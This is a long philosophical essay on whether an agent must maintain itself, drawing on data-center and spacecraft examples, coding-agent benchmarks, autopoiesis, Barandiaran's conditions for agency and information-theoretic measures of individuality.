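Automation can move work away from a broken server, but the server stays broken. Without technicians, a service lasts until it has too few working machines left.

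Microsoft tested this, in effect, when it sank a sealed data center off the coast of Scotland in 2018. DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* reports that 855 servers ran there for 25 months and eight days with nobody to attend to them. Six of them failed, or 0.7%. In a comparison group of 135 servers in an ordinary data center on land, eight failed, or 5.9%. This agrees with the statement in Microsoft's *Project Natick* that the underwater failure rate was one-eighth of the rate on land. (The RIBA Journal's *Microsoft plunges data centers to the bottom of the sea* gives slightly different numbers, with 864 servers and eight failures.)

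At the same rate, the vessel would have lost about 29 servers in ten years and kept about 97% of them. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because old parts fail more often than new ones. It is also based on only six failures. But it suggests that well-protected servers can go for years without physical repair.

The researchers at Microsoft suspected that the difference arose mainly because they had filled the vessel with nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and because nobody was inside to bump into the equipment. If the second reason is right, technicians cause some of the failures they are there to fix. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the vessel differed from the data center on land in both ways and also had steadier temperatures.

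The vessel also depended on people. It needed electricity, and Microsoft's network and security teams helped connect it to the rest of the company. Microsoft has since ended the project. Noelle Walsh, who ran the company's data center operations, told DCD that Microsoft was interested in robots mainly for moving heavy servers and still needed people.

If the grid failed and nobody delivered more fuel for the backup generators, the shop would probably keep running for days rather than months. A typical data center has batteries that last for minutes and diesel generators that run until the fuel is gone. Large AI data centers also make the grid harder to run. Meta's engineers found that when thousands of GPUs paused or resumed together, power demand could change by tens of megawatts at once.

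The shop could do without chip manufacturers for much longer, as long as its existing machines and spares lasted. The spacecraft Voyager 1 is an extreme example of hardware that nobody can replace. It left Earth in 1977, and on November 14, 2023, it stopped sending readable data. NASA (2024) reports that in March 2024 engineers obtained a copy of the memory from the onboard computer that prepares data for transmission, and found that about 3% of it was corrupted. They traced the fault to a single chip, which had either worn out or been hit by a particle from space.

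The engineers could not repair the chip, so they moved its code elsewhere in memory. No free space was large enough for all of it, so they divided the code into sections, stored these in different places and corrected every reference to the old locations. They sent the first section on April 18. A radio signal takes about 22.5 hours to reach the spacecraft and as long to return, so they learned only on April 20 that the fix had worked. According to Scientific American, getting data from all the remaining instruments again took more than six months of work.

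During the fault, Voyager 1 still received commands and otherwise operated normally. Without the engineers, it would have kept flying and transmitting, but nobody could have used the data. Even on hardware that had lasted 46 years without a technician, the software needed people when something unexpected happened.

### AI agents as maintainers

AI systems now do some of the work of programmers like these. *Coding agents*, which are language models with tools for reading, editing and testing code, can find the relevant part of a large program, change several files and check the result. Most tests of these agents consist of separate tasks. SWE-bench, for example, gives an agent a problem reported in a real project and judges the solution with the project's own tests.

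Long-term maintenance is harder than a single repair because an agent's earlier mistakes affect its later work. *SWE-CI* (2026) tests this with 100 tasks from real projects, each covering on average 233 days of history and 71 consecutive changes. Agents work through dozens of rounds of analysis and coding. In *SWE-Milestone* (2026), the 12 models tested scored over 80% on isolated tasks but only 38.03% when each task built on the ones before. The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better, but the gap is a good reason not to judge a maintainer by single repairs.

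An agent can make its own later work harder by writing code that works but is difficult to change, or by leaving errors that cause later tests to fail. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) presents a way to tell these problems apart. An agent attempts the same task twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier changes and once from its own. The benchmark contains 100 sequences of three tasks, drawn from 50 projects. The kind of project also matters. *SWE-Chain* (2026) points out that some other benchmarks have agents extend code they wrote themselves, which is different from maintaining a mature program that people built.

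Google and Anthropic have both said that AI systems write a large share of their new code. That share measures who produced the text, but somebody still has to decide what the code should do and whether to accept it. When Google gave a figure in 2024, it added that its engineers reviewed the code.

This matters for volunteer projects, where writing code is often not the bottleneck. Collin had plenty of code from Jia Tan, but he lacked the time to check it and a reliable way to decide whom to trust. A coding agent that sent him equally polished patches would have left him with the same problem. *TwoStepDemocracy* similarly argues that as agents produce more code, the scarce resource becomes coordination, such as deciding which problems matter and which changes to accept. Agents could also review changes, which might relieve maintainers considerably, but *BurnRiSc* still lists whether coding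 agents reduce burnout as an open question.

*Dalek* gives a small example of the difference between repairing something and deciding to repair it. The system it describes keeps a written description of its own parts. In one experiment, the experimenter removed the part that lets the system copy itself, then sent it a specification of what that part had to do. The system's language model wrote a replacement, another component tested it, and the system installed it. The new code differed from the original but did the same job. The system then copied itself, and the copy used the new part it had inherited to make another copy. This was a single run, and the experimenter had decided what to restore.

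In another experiment, which used a simple stand-in for the language model, the system did find the damage by itself. The experimenter stopped the system and deleted the records of one component. After a restart, the system compared its parts with its description and rebuilt the missing one. But every such repair goes through one part, and if that part fails with no successor in place, the system cannot install a new one, even though the description lists it. This kind of repair also would not help the shop when the bank changes its interface, because the parts would all match a description that was out of date.

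The experimenter also had to restart the system, because a stopped machine cannot restart itself, although another machine can do it. All of these repairs took place in software, on a computer that someone else supplied. The system cannot replace a failed disk or restore the power.

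## Whether an agent must maintain itself

A system that repairs its own software but runs on a computer that people look after does only part of its own maintenance. This makes it a worse agent only if edbs is right that the better a thing persists without help, the better an agent it is. Philosophers and biologists who asked what separates organisms from machines have argued more fully for this premise than the comment thread does.

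### From Kant's watch to self-producing systems

Immanuel Kant compared a watch with a tree in his *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). In both, the parts serve one another, but one wheel of a watch can only move another wheel, not make one. The watch can't replace a missing wheel or repair itself when it stops. A tree's leaves feed the trunk, which grows new leaves. The tree also heals some of its wounds, and its seeds grow into other trees. Kant concluded that a machine has only the power to move, while an organism also has the power to form, which lets it organize matter that was not organized before.

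In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela based a theory of life on a similar contrast. A cell's enzymes help build its membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to work. Maturana and Varela called systems like this *autopoietic*, or self-producing. An *allopoietic* system produces something other than itself, as a car factory produces cars.

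Most programs are allopoietic, meaning that they produce something other than themselves. A payroll program, for example, produces payslips. A compiler comes closer to self-production, because it can produce a working copy of itself when a programmer gives it its own source code. But the running compiler doesn't depend on this copy and would finish its work even if someone deleted the copy. A cell, by contrast, soon stops working if it loses the membrane it produces.

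This is a theory of what it takes to be alive, and it doesn't by itself explain agency. Around 2000, several researchers extended it by tracing agency to the way living things sustain themselves.

### Three conditions for agency

The most explicit version comes from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, a paper of 2009. They start with a description that they hope nobody will dispute: an agent is a system that does something by itself, in some environment, according to goals or norms. From this they derive three conditions:

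- *Individuality*: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings and doesn't need an observer to do this for it.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is an active source of its interaction with its surroundings.
- *Normativity*: the system regulates this interaction by norms that its own organization generates.

A bacterium that swims toward sugar meets all three conditions. A gas in a container lacks individuality, because only the container holds it together. When water passes through a cell's membrane by osmosis, the cell may benefit, but it isn't the source of the movement. A kitten benefits in the same passive way when its mother warms it. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from that person's body, but they follow no norm, so they aren't actions.

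The asymmetry condition is difficult to state precisely. Defining the agent as the side that supplies the energy runs into trouble with a gliding bird, which gets most of its energy from the wind. Barandiaran and colleagues object to measuring which side has more statistical influence on the other. They argue that a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it differ physically for only a split second. After that, gravity and air dominate both descents, so statistics would probably miss the difference without many nearly identical cases. This is a problem for edbs's hope of testing for agenthood by measuring flows of information.

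Their own solution is that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they interact. The equations for S and E are symmetrical, since each side affects the other. The equation for p, which represents conditions in Q, breaks the symmetry because the agent alone changes those conditions during some period T. For example, a diver's leg muscles remove the support of the ground, and gravity then causes the fall.

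This asymmetry could distinguish the bacterium from its pond, which a Markov blanket can't do. But Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeler can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as an ordinary part of the interaction. Until someone finds a principled way to choose, the asymmetry depends partly on how the modeler writes the equations.

### Why individuality might have to come from the system

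Barandiaran and colleagues base their case for individuality on an argument from the philosopher Hans Jonas. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Jonas thought that all artifacts get their identity from people in this way. But the person doing the grouping must already be an individual. If that person's individuality also came from an observer, we would need another observer to explain it, and so on forever. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore conclude that an agent must define itself.

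The argument shows that some things must be individuals without an observer's help, but not that every agent must be. Not every book can be a copy, because somebody had to write the first one, but the copies are still books. Similarly, living observers could be individuals in their own right while some other agents get their boundaries from those observers.

The argument for normativity is better. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) bases agency on systems that maintain themselves far from equilibrium, which need a steady supply of energy to avoid running down. A cell falls apart if it stops working properly, so some of its activities help it continue and others harm it, whether or not anyone is watching. A cup of coffee, by contrast, can't cool to room temperature well or badly. If actions need a standard of success that belongs to the agent, self-maintenance could provide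 that standard, but the argument doesn't rule out other sources.

### A milder requirement than edbs's

Barandiaran and colleagues also formally define an agent as a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other. Each process would tend to run down on its own. The network must also change how it interacts with its environment in ways that help maintain some of its processes.

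This requires less than edbs does, because the network can depend on help to survive as long as its own activity contributes. The definition also applies to one kind of interaction at a time. A hospital patient isn't the agent when a nurse changes their bandage, but may be one when they get up to fetch a glass of water.

The network does not have to be alive, either. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that a set of habits could sustain itself much as a metabolism does. For example, someone who runs every morning stays fit enough to enjoy running, and friends who run make it harder to stop. The habit then has its own conditions for continuing, separate from those that keep the body alive. On this view, something could be an agent even if other people maintain its body or computer.

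### The online shop's program

The shop's process can meet the asymmetry condition to some extent. Many web programs refuse new connections when overloaded. A program that does this changes the conditions under which its customers can affect it, much as a cell changes what its membrane lets through.

It is harder to say whether the process meets the normativity condition. The engineers want orders to go through, but the process would keep running if nobody ever bought anything. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system shouldn't count as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms imposed from outside, such as a function someone else chose for it to optimize. But the process also has conditions for its own survival. If it deletes old stored results when memory runs short, because the kernel would otherwise end it, its activity helps it survive. A programmer wrote that rule, but a bacterium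 didn't design its own chemistry either, and the definition concerns how a system works now, regardless of its origin.

The process meets the individuality criterion least well. The kernel allocates its memory and protects that memory from other processes, so the process neither builds nor repairs its own boundary.

A group of processes might come closer to meeting the definition, but this reveals a problem with it. Consider two short scripts that check each other every minute. If one has stopped, the other requests a restart from the kernel. Both leak memory, so either one alone would eventually crash for good. Each script depends on and enables the other, and their requests to the kernel keep the pair running. The pair seems to satisfy the definition, but few people would call it a genuine agent.

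Barandiaran and colleagues have a possible answer in a footnote, where they say that regulation must come from the system as a whole, not from a part that applies a fixed rule regardless of what the rest is doing. This would exclude the scripts. It might also exclude animal reflexes, which can be just as fixed and local, and the paper leaves their status open. One could instead object that the kernel, not the scripts, really does the restarting, but then the definition would also have to specify how much of the work a system must do itself.

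### Language models and the agents built on them

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the same three conditions to large language models. They conclude that the models lack individuality and normativity and only partly meet the asymmetry condition.

On individuality, they point out that people build and maintain the model and that its conversations don't change it. They compare it to the main character of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. They also find it hard to tell whether the individual would be the input, the weights or the hardware.

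Perrier and Bennett (2025) similarly argue in *Position* that agents with memory and tools remain stateless underneath and respond too strongly to small changes of wording, which makes their identity unstable. They recommend that developers measure properties such as continuity and consistency before, during and after deployment. This suggests that individuality could vary between agents, even if they all use similar models.

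Memory may matter more than Barandiaran and Almendros allow. Suppose an assistant writes notes at the end of each day and reads them the next morning. Monday's notes affect what it does on Tuesday, and therefore which notes it writes that evening. If a pattern of behavior keeps leading the assistant to write notes that make it repeat the pattern, the pattern begins to resemble a self-sustaining habit. The developers still keep the notes safe, but a person's habits also depend on a body that those habits didn't create. Whether any current assistant has a pattern like this that is strong enough to resist disturbance is an empirical question.

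On normativity, Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a model's goals come from its training and its users, and that it loses nothing if it fails. Its output resembles purposeful text because people with purposes wrote the text it learned from. They add that models can find errors in their own earlier output only if someone asks. This was a fair description of early chatbots, but coding agents now routinely test and correct their own work without a new request. The objection about goals still holds, because training and the user's instructions determine what counts as an error.

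A company could switch off any agent that earned less than the cost of its server. The agent's survival would then depend on its actions, as a bacterium's does. But unlike a bacterium's need for food, this rule could be cancelled by the company at any time. People who hold that norms must come from the system's own organization would probably say that the rule is the company's rather than the agent's own.

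The extra software helps a model most with the asymmetry condition. A bare model produces text only in response to a prompt. When it can read its own output, make plans and use tools, it influences much of what it will process next. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that this makes the model less reactive, but they don't think it is enough for agency unless the other two conditions are also met.

Barandiaran and Almendros classify chatbots as "interlocutor automata", which carry on conversations without purposes of their own. In their view, a machine performs *operations*, which outsiders can interpret as serving some end, while an agent performs *actions*, whose ends come from the agent. They contrast a person who reaches for a bicycle with a person whom the wind blows toward it. The example shows that actions need a purpose, but not that every purpose must arise from self-maintenance, which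 is the point in dispute. They also say that language models comfortably count as agents on computational theories of mind, which equate thinking with processing information. Whether the models count as agents therefore depends on the theory of agency one starts with, so the verdict can't be used as evidence for that theory.

### Blankets that the system did not make

A version of this dispute arises in work on the free energy principle. In 2018 Michael Kirchhoff and colleagues tried to distinguish organisms from other things that have Markov blankets. They gave the example of two pendulum clocks on the same beam, which gradually fall into step because each affects the other through the wood. Each clock then behaves as if it were inferring the other's motion, which they called "mere" active inference. *Adaptive* active inference requires a system to model the effects of its possible actions,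 so that it can choose ones that keep it within the conditions it needs to survive.

This definition excludes clocks and rocks, which the simpler definitions let in. But it combines two abilities that can exist separately. A chess program looks ahead by comparing the results of many possible moves, but not in order to stay in existence. A plant that seals a wound helps to keep itself alive, perhaps without comparing any possible futures.

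A system's ability to look ahead also doesn't explain how its boundary formed. *Who tailors the blanket?* (Suzuki, Miyahara and Miyazono, 2022), a response to Bruineberg and colleagues, objects that active inference presupposes a Markov blanket and does not generate one. Organisms produce the boundary between themselves and their surroundings, and the paper argues that the blanket leaves this activity out.

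The objection is correct about what the formalism describes, as a running program illustrates. The kernel sets up a process's memory before the process executes its first instruction. From then on, the process may have the same statistical relationship with its environment as if it had built the boundary itself. Anyone who thinks it matters for agency who or what made the boundary therefore has to add a condition about this and defend it separately.

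Mortal computation offers one such condition. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, introduced the term in 2022 for computing in which a system's knowledge can't be separated from the hardware that learned it. When the hardware fails, the knowledge is lost. Ordinary software is "immortal" because people can copy a program and its weights to a new machine. *Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) develops the idea into a proposed framework for machines modeled on organisms, drawing on thermodynamics, the free energy principle and the philosophy of life and death.

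A mortal computer has a reason to look after its hardware that ordinary software lacks. If an agent needs something to lose, making it a mortal computer may be a good way to provide that. But the possibility of a backup doesn't by itself stop something from being an agent. Laboratories freeze samples of bacteria and revive them years later, and freezing some bacteria doesn't make their relatives that are still growing worse agents.

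### Definitions that leave maintenance out

Several well-known accounts of agency don't address who maintains the agent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett says we take the *intentional stance* toward something when we predict its behavior by treating it as having beliefs and desires. We could in theory predict a chess program's next move by calculating what every transistor will do, but it is much easier to assume that the program wants to win and knows the rules. For Dennett, a thing has beliefs and desires if this strategy predicts its behavior reliably and in detail.

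Under the intentional stance, the chess program is an agent whether or not technicians replace its disks. A rock isn't, because assuming that it wants to stay where it is doesn't improve on the predictions we can make from physics. The intentional stance is therefore better at excluding the rock than a definition based on boundaries, and it doesn't require agents to maintain themselves.

Barandiaran and colleagues would object that such agency depends on an observer. McGann (2014), in *Situated Agency*, asks whether agency is an essential characteristic of some systems or only something people ascribe to them. Dennett's position lies between these two, because an observer decides whether to adopt the intentional stance but can't decide whether it will work. For example, someone who predicts a chess program's moves by assuming it wants to lose will usually be wrong.

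Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind offered a test that relies less on the observer. They proposed that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Suppose the online shop's program gives discounts to increase sales, and customers begin to take discounts as a sign of poor quality. A program that follows a fixed rule would keep offering them, but one that learns from its sales figures would stop. The learning program therefore counts as an agent, even if technicians maintain both programs in the same way.

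This test also requires deciding where a program ends. The shop's engineers would eventually notice that discounts were driving customers away and rewrite the fixed rule. If the engineers count as part of the system, then a system with a fixed rule passes the test too.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) builds on this test. It defines *functional agency* as a matter of degree, and requires a system to generate actions toward an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. A thermostat doesn't qualify because its rule never changes. A language model can adapt to a conversation without changing its weights. Some robotic hands can update their policy when a finger becomes less responsive, so they compensate for damage they can't repair.

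In this framework, an agent's environment includes the computers it runs on, so replacing a server changes the agent's surroundings and not the agent. Miehling and colleagues also say that functional agency is autonomy in *means*, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. They distinguish this from autonomy in *ends*, the ability to generate one's own goals, for which they cite Barandiaran and colleagues. A program could have a lot of autonomy in means and none in ends, so much of the dispute over whether software is an agent disappears once people say which kind they mean. People still disagree about whether autonomy in ends requires self-maintenance.

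van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, propose a threshold for artificial agents in which goals matter more. An agent's actions and goals must always depend on its accessible history, its repertoire of adaptive behavior and its environment, and must influence these in turn. An assistant could in principle meet this requirement while somebody else looked after its hardware, since repair isn't among the factors.

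Cotton-Barratt and Douglas go further and question whether an agent has to be a single system. They list four things that agents generally have: goals, the ability to plan, awareness of their situation, and the means to carry out a plan. A person usually has all four, but other systems can supply some of them. Someone might ask a coach for a plan, or a doctor for both a diagnosis and a treatment. In their example of a company, the goal is to increase shareholder value, the board supplies plans and much of the awareness, and the company as a legal entity takes the formal action.

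The same reasoning could apply to maintenance, although the essay doesn't apply it there. If an agent can get its plans from an adviser, it isn't obvious why it can't get its repairs from an engineer. Someone who thinks an agent must maintain itself could reply that repairs keep it in existence, while plans only help it decide what to do. That difference makes repairs more urgent, but it doesn't show that the agent must make them itself. A person who will die without a surgeon's help can still make decisions before the operation.

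### Why the agents we know maintain themselves

The reader in the 2024 thread who argued that agents could persist for other reasons also explained why self-maintenance seems essential. Most agents we meet have adapted to preserve their own boundaries independently and reliably. The reader suspected that this was mainly for "anthropic reasons", meaning that our observations are a biased sample. Evolution produced nearly all the agents we know, in places where nobody would repair them, and those that couldn't maintain themselves died out. Someone who had studied only wild plants might similarly conclude that every plant has to find its own water, although people water the plants in greenhouses.

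The reader added that an agent's ability to preserve its boundary depends on its environment. A program's environment includes people who want it to continue, which is a good reason for it to persist. The reader also described a content recommendation system that tries to hold some quantity steady. If it were powerful enough, it could distort the world in strange and harmful ways even without any drive to preserve its boundary.

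This explanation weakens the inference from familiar agents to all agents, but self-maintenance may still matter, since features that evolved together may depend on one another. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* suggests one way that intelligence may depend on self-maintenance. Cells die, genes mutate and bodies change, so living things can't rely on their own parts and have to keep rebuilding their abilities. The paper treats this continuous rebuilding as one source of flexible intelligence.

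Its examples are impressive. The heads of planarian flatworms quickly disintegrate in a barium solution. The worms then grow new heads that work in barium, with changes in the activity of only a handful of genes, although they had never faced this problem in their history. Tadpoles with eyes grafted onto their tails can learn to use them, even when the eyes connect to the spinal cord rather than directly to the brain.

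If the paper is right, self-maintenance may be an important cause of flexible agency in nature, but that doesn't make it part of the definition of agency. Most people learn arithmetic from a teacher, but someone who learned it alone can still do arithmetic. Similarly, training might make software flexible even if the software doesn't maintain itself.

Another reader in the thread thought robustness to disruption might matter more than boundaries, at least for the dangers of AI. Maintaining a boundary could be just one good way to become robust. On this view, a program that a large team repairs within minutes may be harder to disrupt than one that repairs itself slowly.

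### Simulated cells and self-copying programs

Some programs contain things that build and repair their own boundaries, even though people look after the computer. In 1974 Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a simple model of a self-producing cell. Particles move around on a grid according to these rules:

1. Most particles are *substrate*, and one is a *catalyst*. When two substrate particles meet beside the catalyst, they combine into a *link*.
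2. Links can join into a chain, and a chain can close into a ring around the catalyst.
3. Substrate can pass through the ring, but the catalyst and loose links cannot.
4. Links sometimes decay back into substrate, which can leave a gap in the ring.
5. Loose links inside the ring drift into the gap and close it.

The ring keeps the catalyst and the loose links together, and they supply the material that repairs the ring. Maturana and Varela saw this circular dependence in living cells.

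The model also depended partly on its programmers. When Barry McMullin tried to reproduce it in the 1990s, the published rules didn't work well enough, because too many of the loose links joined up with each other and were no longer free to fill gaps. The original program turned out to contain an extra rule, missing from the paper, that prevented this.

The simulated cell largely meets the requirement of individuality, because its own activity produces and repairs its boundary. It also has a simple norm, since a gap that stays open too long destroys it. But the substrate drifts in by itself, and the cell does nothing to control the flow. In this respect it resembles a real cell during osmosis, so it isn't an agent by the standards of Barandiaran and colleagues. The chess program can't repair anything, but attributing goals to it makes its behavior much easier to predict. Self-maintenance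 and goal-directed behavior can therefore each occur without the other.

If someone improved the model so that the cell could open and close its ring and move toward areas with more substrate, the cell would seem to meet all three conditions, because Barandiaran and colleagues don't require the processes to be chemical. Yet it would depend on people as much as the online shop does. If a memory error deleted one link, the cell could fill the gap as usual, but it could do nothing about a power cut or an error in the code that moves the particles.

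The rules of the grid play the same part for the simulated cell as the laws of chemistry do for a bacterium, which doesn't maintain those laws. So the fact that the computer carries out every step doesn't show that the cell only seems to maintain itself. Unlike the laws of chemistry, though, the grid's rules hold only while people keep the computer running. On a computer that never failed, the cell would no longer need anyone's help, although nothing about the cell would have changed.

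edbs's premise is therefore ambiguous. If it concerns how a system is organized, then software can satisfy it while people do all the work on the hardware. If it concerns how long the system would last in the physical world without help, the simulated cell fails along with every other program on the machine. This second reading is a reasonable measure of robustness. But it makes the cell a better or worse agent depending on the quality of the power supply, which is hard to accept if agency is about what a system does.

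Programs that copy themselves complicate the question further. Around 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray created *Tierra*, a simulated computer that he filled with short programs. Each program measured its own length, requested a block of memory, copied itself there and started the copy. Copying errors produced variants, which competed for memory and processor time. When the memory filled, a part of the simulator that Ray called the "reaper" removed programs, starting mostly with the oldest and those that had made the most errors.

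Tierra's programs reproduce but don't repair themselves, so if an error damages an instruction, the damage stays. They don't build their own boundaries either. The simulator lets other programs read a program's block of memory but not write to it, and Ray compared this protection to a membrane. Kant's tree grows, heals and produces other trees, while a program in Tierra only reproduces. A successful line of programs can still continue long after its first member is gone, because its members reproduce faster than the reaper removes them.

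## Degrees of dependence on others

edbs calls a thing agent-like to the degree that it persists "without help", but doesn't define help. An engineer who fixes a crashed program clearly helps it. It is less clear whether the power station helps the program too, and if so, whether the sun helps a tree. We have to settle this before comparing a program with an organism. Otherwise the program may look more dependent only because we have counted more of its surroundings as help.

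### Four kinds of help

The online shop's program gets help of four kinds:

- *supply*: the grid provides electricity, and manufacturers provide new disks;
- *repair*: engineers correct faults, and adapt the code when the bank changes its interface;
- *boundary enforcement*: the kernel and the processor keep other processes out of its memory;
- *copying*: engineers install the program on new machines when the old ones wear out.

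A system may need a lot of one kind of help and none of another. A potted plant needs someone to water it, but it seals its own wounds. The simulated cell closed the gaps in its own ring, but people had to keep the computer running. Ray's programs in Tierra copied themselves, but the simulator protected their memory.

Systems also differ in what they do to get help. A farmer may mend a stone wall every spring, but the wall does nothing to bring the farmer there. When a newborn is hungry, it cries and a parent comes. Similarly, the shop's program can send its operators an alarm when orders stop going through. One can test whether a system brings about the help it gets by changing its behavior while leaving the helpers as able and willing as before. If someone muted the shop's alarm, the operators would be just as skilled, but they would often arrive too late.

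A system can attract help without intending to, as a flower does when its nectar draws the bees that pollinate it. Some systems also adjust their behavior to keep help coming. A newborn cries harder if nobody comes, whereas a flower's color stays much the same even if few bees visit. A system that can only call for repairs does less to maintain itself than one that can repair itself, but more than a wall, which can do neither.

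### How well a system's past predicts its future

One way to put a number on dependence is to ask whether a system's future comes from its own past or from its surroundings. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, define individuals as collections of parts that carry information from their own past into their future. They treat individuality as a matter of degree. If S is the system's present state, E is the present state of its environment and S′ is the system's next state, they split the information that S and E together give about S′ in two ways:

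I(S, E; S′) = I(S; S′) + I(E; S′ | S)

I(S, E; S′) = I(E; S′) + I(S; S′ | E)

The top line gives the system credit for everything its own present state predicts, and gives the environment only what is left. The bottom line gives the environment credit first. Krakauer and colleagues take three measures from these lines (the letter A has nothing to do with Critch's active boundary):

- A* = I(S; S′), which shows how well the system's present state predicts its next one;
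- A = I(S; S′ | E), which shows what the system's state adds for someone who already knows the environment;
- nC = I(E; S′ | S), which shows what the environment adds for someone who already knows the system.

They associate a high A* with organisms and a high A with colonies, such as groups of microbes, which regulate themselves through constant interaction with their surroundings. A high nC means the environment largely drives the system, as temperature differences in a fluid drive a vortex.

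nC looks like a measure of dependence, but it really measures how much news comes in from outside. Customers' orders are hard to predict, so they raise the shop's nC even though they do nothing to repair it. Electricity that never fails adds nothing to nC, because someone who knows the program's state learns nothing more from hearing that the power is on as usual.

A small example shows the same problem with repairs. Suppose a program has one bit of memory, equally likely to be 0 or 1. The table gives the three measures, in bits, for four arrangements.

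| What happens at each step | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program keeps its own bit, and nobody else has a copy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The program keeps its own bit, and an operator has a copy but never uses it | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The program loses its bit, and an operator restores it from a copy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| An operator replaces the bit with a new random one | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two middle rows have identical values, even though the program in one needs no help and the program in the other would lose its bit at the next step without the operator. The values match because an operator who always restores exactly what was there leaves no statistical trace.

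Krakauer and colleagues found a similar result when they simulated a system that responded strongly to its environment. When the environment changed at random, its influence appeared as a high nC. When the environment had a memory of its own, so that its past predicted its future, A* was high and nC was low, so a more reliable outside influence looked more like the system's own doing.

Distinguishing the two middle rows requires an intervention. If someone changes the operator's copy, the program's bit changes at the next step in one arrangement and stays the same in the other. In *Individuality from information and intervention*, Doubrovinski (2026) develops this idea for cellular automata, simulated grids like the Game of Life, by changing the contents of one region and checking where the change shows up later. Doubrovinski proves that two systems can go through the same history and still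 contain different individuals, so no amount of passive observation is enough to tell them apart. Merely measuring information flows in a running program, as edbs suggests, therefore can't show who keeps it going.

### Scrambling what a system knows

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, use interventions to find out how far a system's survival depends on what it knows about its surroundings. "Knows" here means only that the system's state is correlated with the state of the environment. They start with a *viability function*, which measures how far a system still exists after some period τ:

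V(X_τ) = −H(X_τ) = Σ p(x_τ) log₂ p(x_τ)

X is the system's state, Y is the environment's state, and H is *entropy*, the uncertainty about a state, measured in bits. A living thing stays within a small range of conditions, so its entropy is low and its viability is high. After it dies and decays, its matter could be in far more arrangements.

Next, they scramble the system's information about its environment. They keep the same mix of systems and the same mix of environments but pair them at random:

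p(x₀, y₀) → p(x₀) × p(y₀)

Both versions then run until time τ, and the loss of viability is the value of the information:

ΔV = V(X_τ, actual) − V(X_τ, scrambled)

Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate this with birds that hide food and remember where. If someone moved each bird to a random part of the forest, its memories would be useless, and it would be more likely to die within the year. Rocks moved between fields would last as long as before. The measure therefore excludes rocks, which definitions based on a Markov blanket had trouble doing. A hurricane also scores low, because it lasts equally well over any warm ocean with cool air above it.

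A low score on this measure doesn't mean that a system could survive on its own. The hurricane scores low because it needs no information to find warm water within the hour that Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider, but it would soon dissipate without that water.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also separate information that affects a system's survival from information that doesn't. In one simulation, food lies in one of five places and an agent starts in the middle, knowing exactly where the food is, which takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat food one place away without moving, so it doesn't need to distinguish the middle three places, and only about 1.37 bits affect its survival. They call this *semantic information*, and suggest that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of it. Like edbs, they treat agency as a matter of degree, but they measure it by how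 the system uses information rather than by how little help it gets.

Entropy is a poor measure of survival for software. A server that has crashed for good stays in a single state, so its entropy is zero and its viability, by the formula above, is as high as possible. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that a system can have low entropy and still be unable to maintain itself. They mention an alternative measure, the probability that the system is still in one of its viable states at time τ. This requires a list of those states, which would be extremely hard to draw up for a bacterium but is easy for the shop, where the viable states are those in which customers can place orders.

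Their most useful idea for edbs's question, which they mention only briefly and leave for later work, is to scramble the environment's information about the system instead of the system's information about the environment. Their example is an artificial pancreas, a device that measures a person's blood sugar and delivers the insulin they need. If someone scrambled its readings, it would still contain plenty of insulin but deliver it at the wrong times. One could do the same to the shop by sending its alarms to the operators at random moments. The loss of viability would show how much the shop relies on help that responds to its condition.

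### The removal test with numbers

The removal test applies the same reasoning to the help itself. Suppose that in 20% of months the shop's service suffers a fatal fault, which ends it for good unless someone or something repairs it. If the months are independent, then:

Chance of lasting a year = (1 − 0.2 × share of faults left unrepaired)¹²

If a service has a 20% chance each month of a fault that would end it, and its operators repair 99% of such faults, it has a 0.2% chance of ending each month and about a 98% chance of lasting a year. Without the operators, its chance of lasting a year is 28% if it can repair half of the faults itself, and 7% if nothing repairs them.

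| Who repairs the faults | One month | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators, 99% of faults | 99.8% | 98% | 89% |
| The service itself, 50% of faults | 90% | 28% | 0.2% |
| Nobody | 80% | 7% | under 0.001% |

The standard in edbs is how well a service runs after its operators have gone. By that standard, a service that can repair half its faults is a better agent than one that can repair none, because its chance of surviving is 28% rather than 7%. But over a month their chances are almost equal, and over five years both are nearly certain to fail. Any statement about how well a system persists without help therefore needs to specify a period of time.

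The result also depends on which other help stays in place. Suppose the service repairs half of its faults and the operators repair 99% of the rest. It then has a 99% chance of lasting a year, compared with 98% without self-repair. Self-repair therefore adds about one percentage point when the operators are there and 21 points when they are not. Someone who tested only well-staffed services might conclude that self-repair hardly matters.

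The test can also measure how much the service helps to bring about its own repair. Suppose the alarm stops working and the operators hear about problems only from angry customers, so they repair just 60% of the fatal faults in time. The service's chance of lasting a year falls from 98% to 37%. Although the operators still do every repair, the service's own alarm makes a large difference to its survival.

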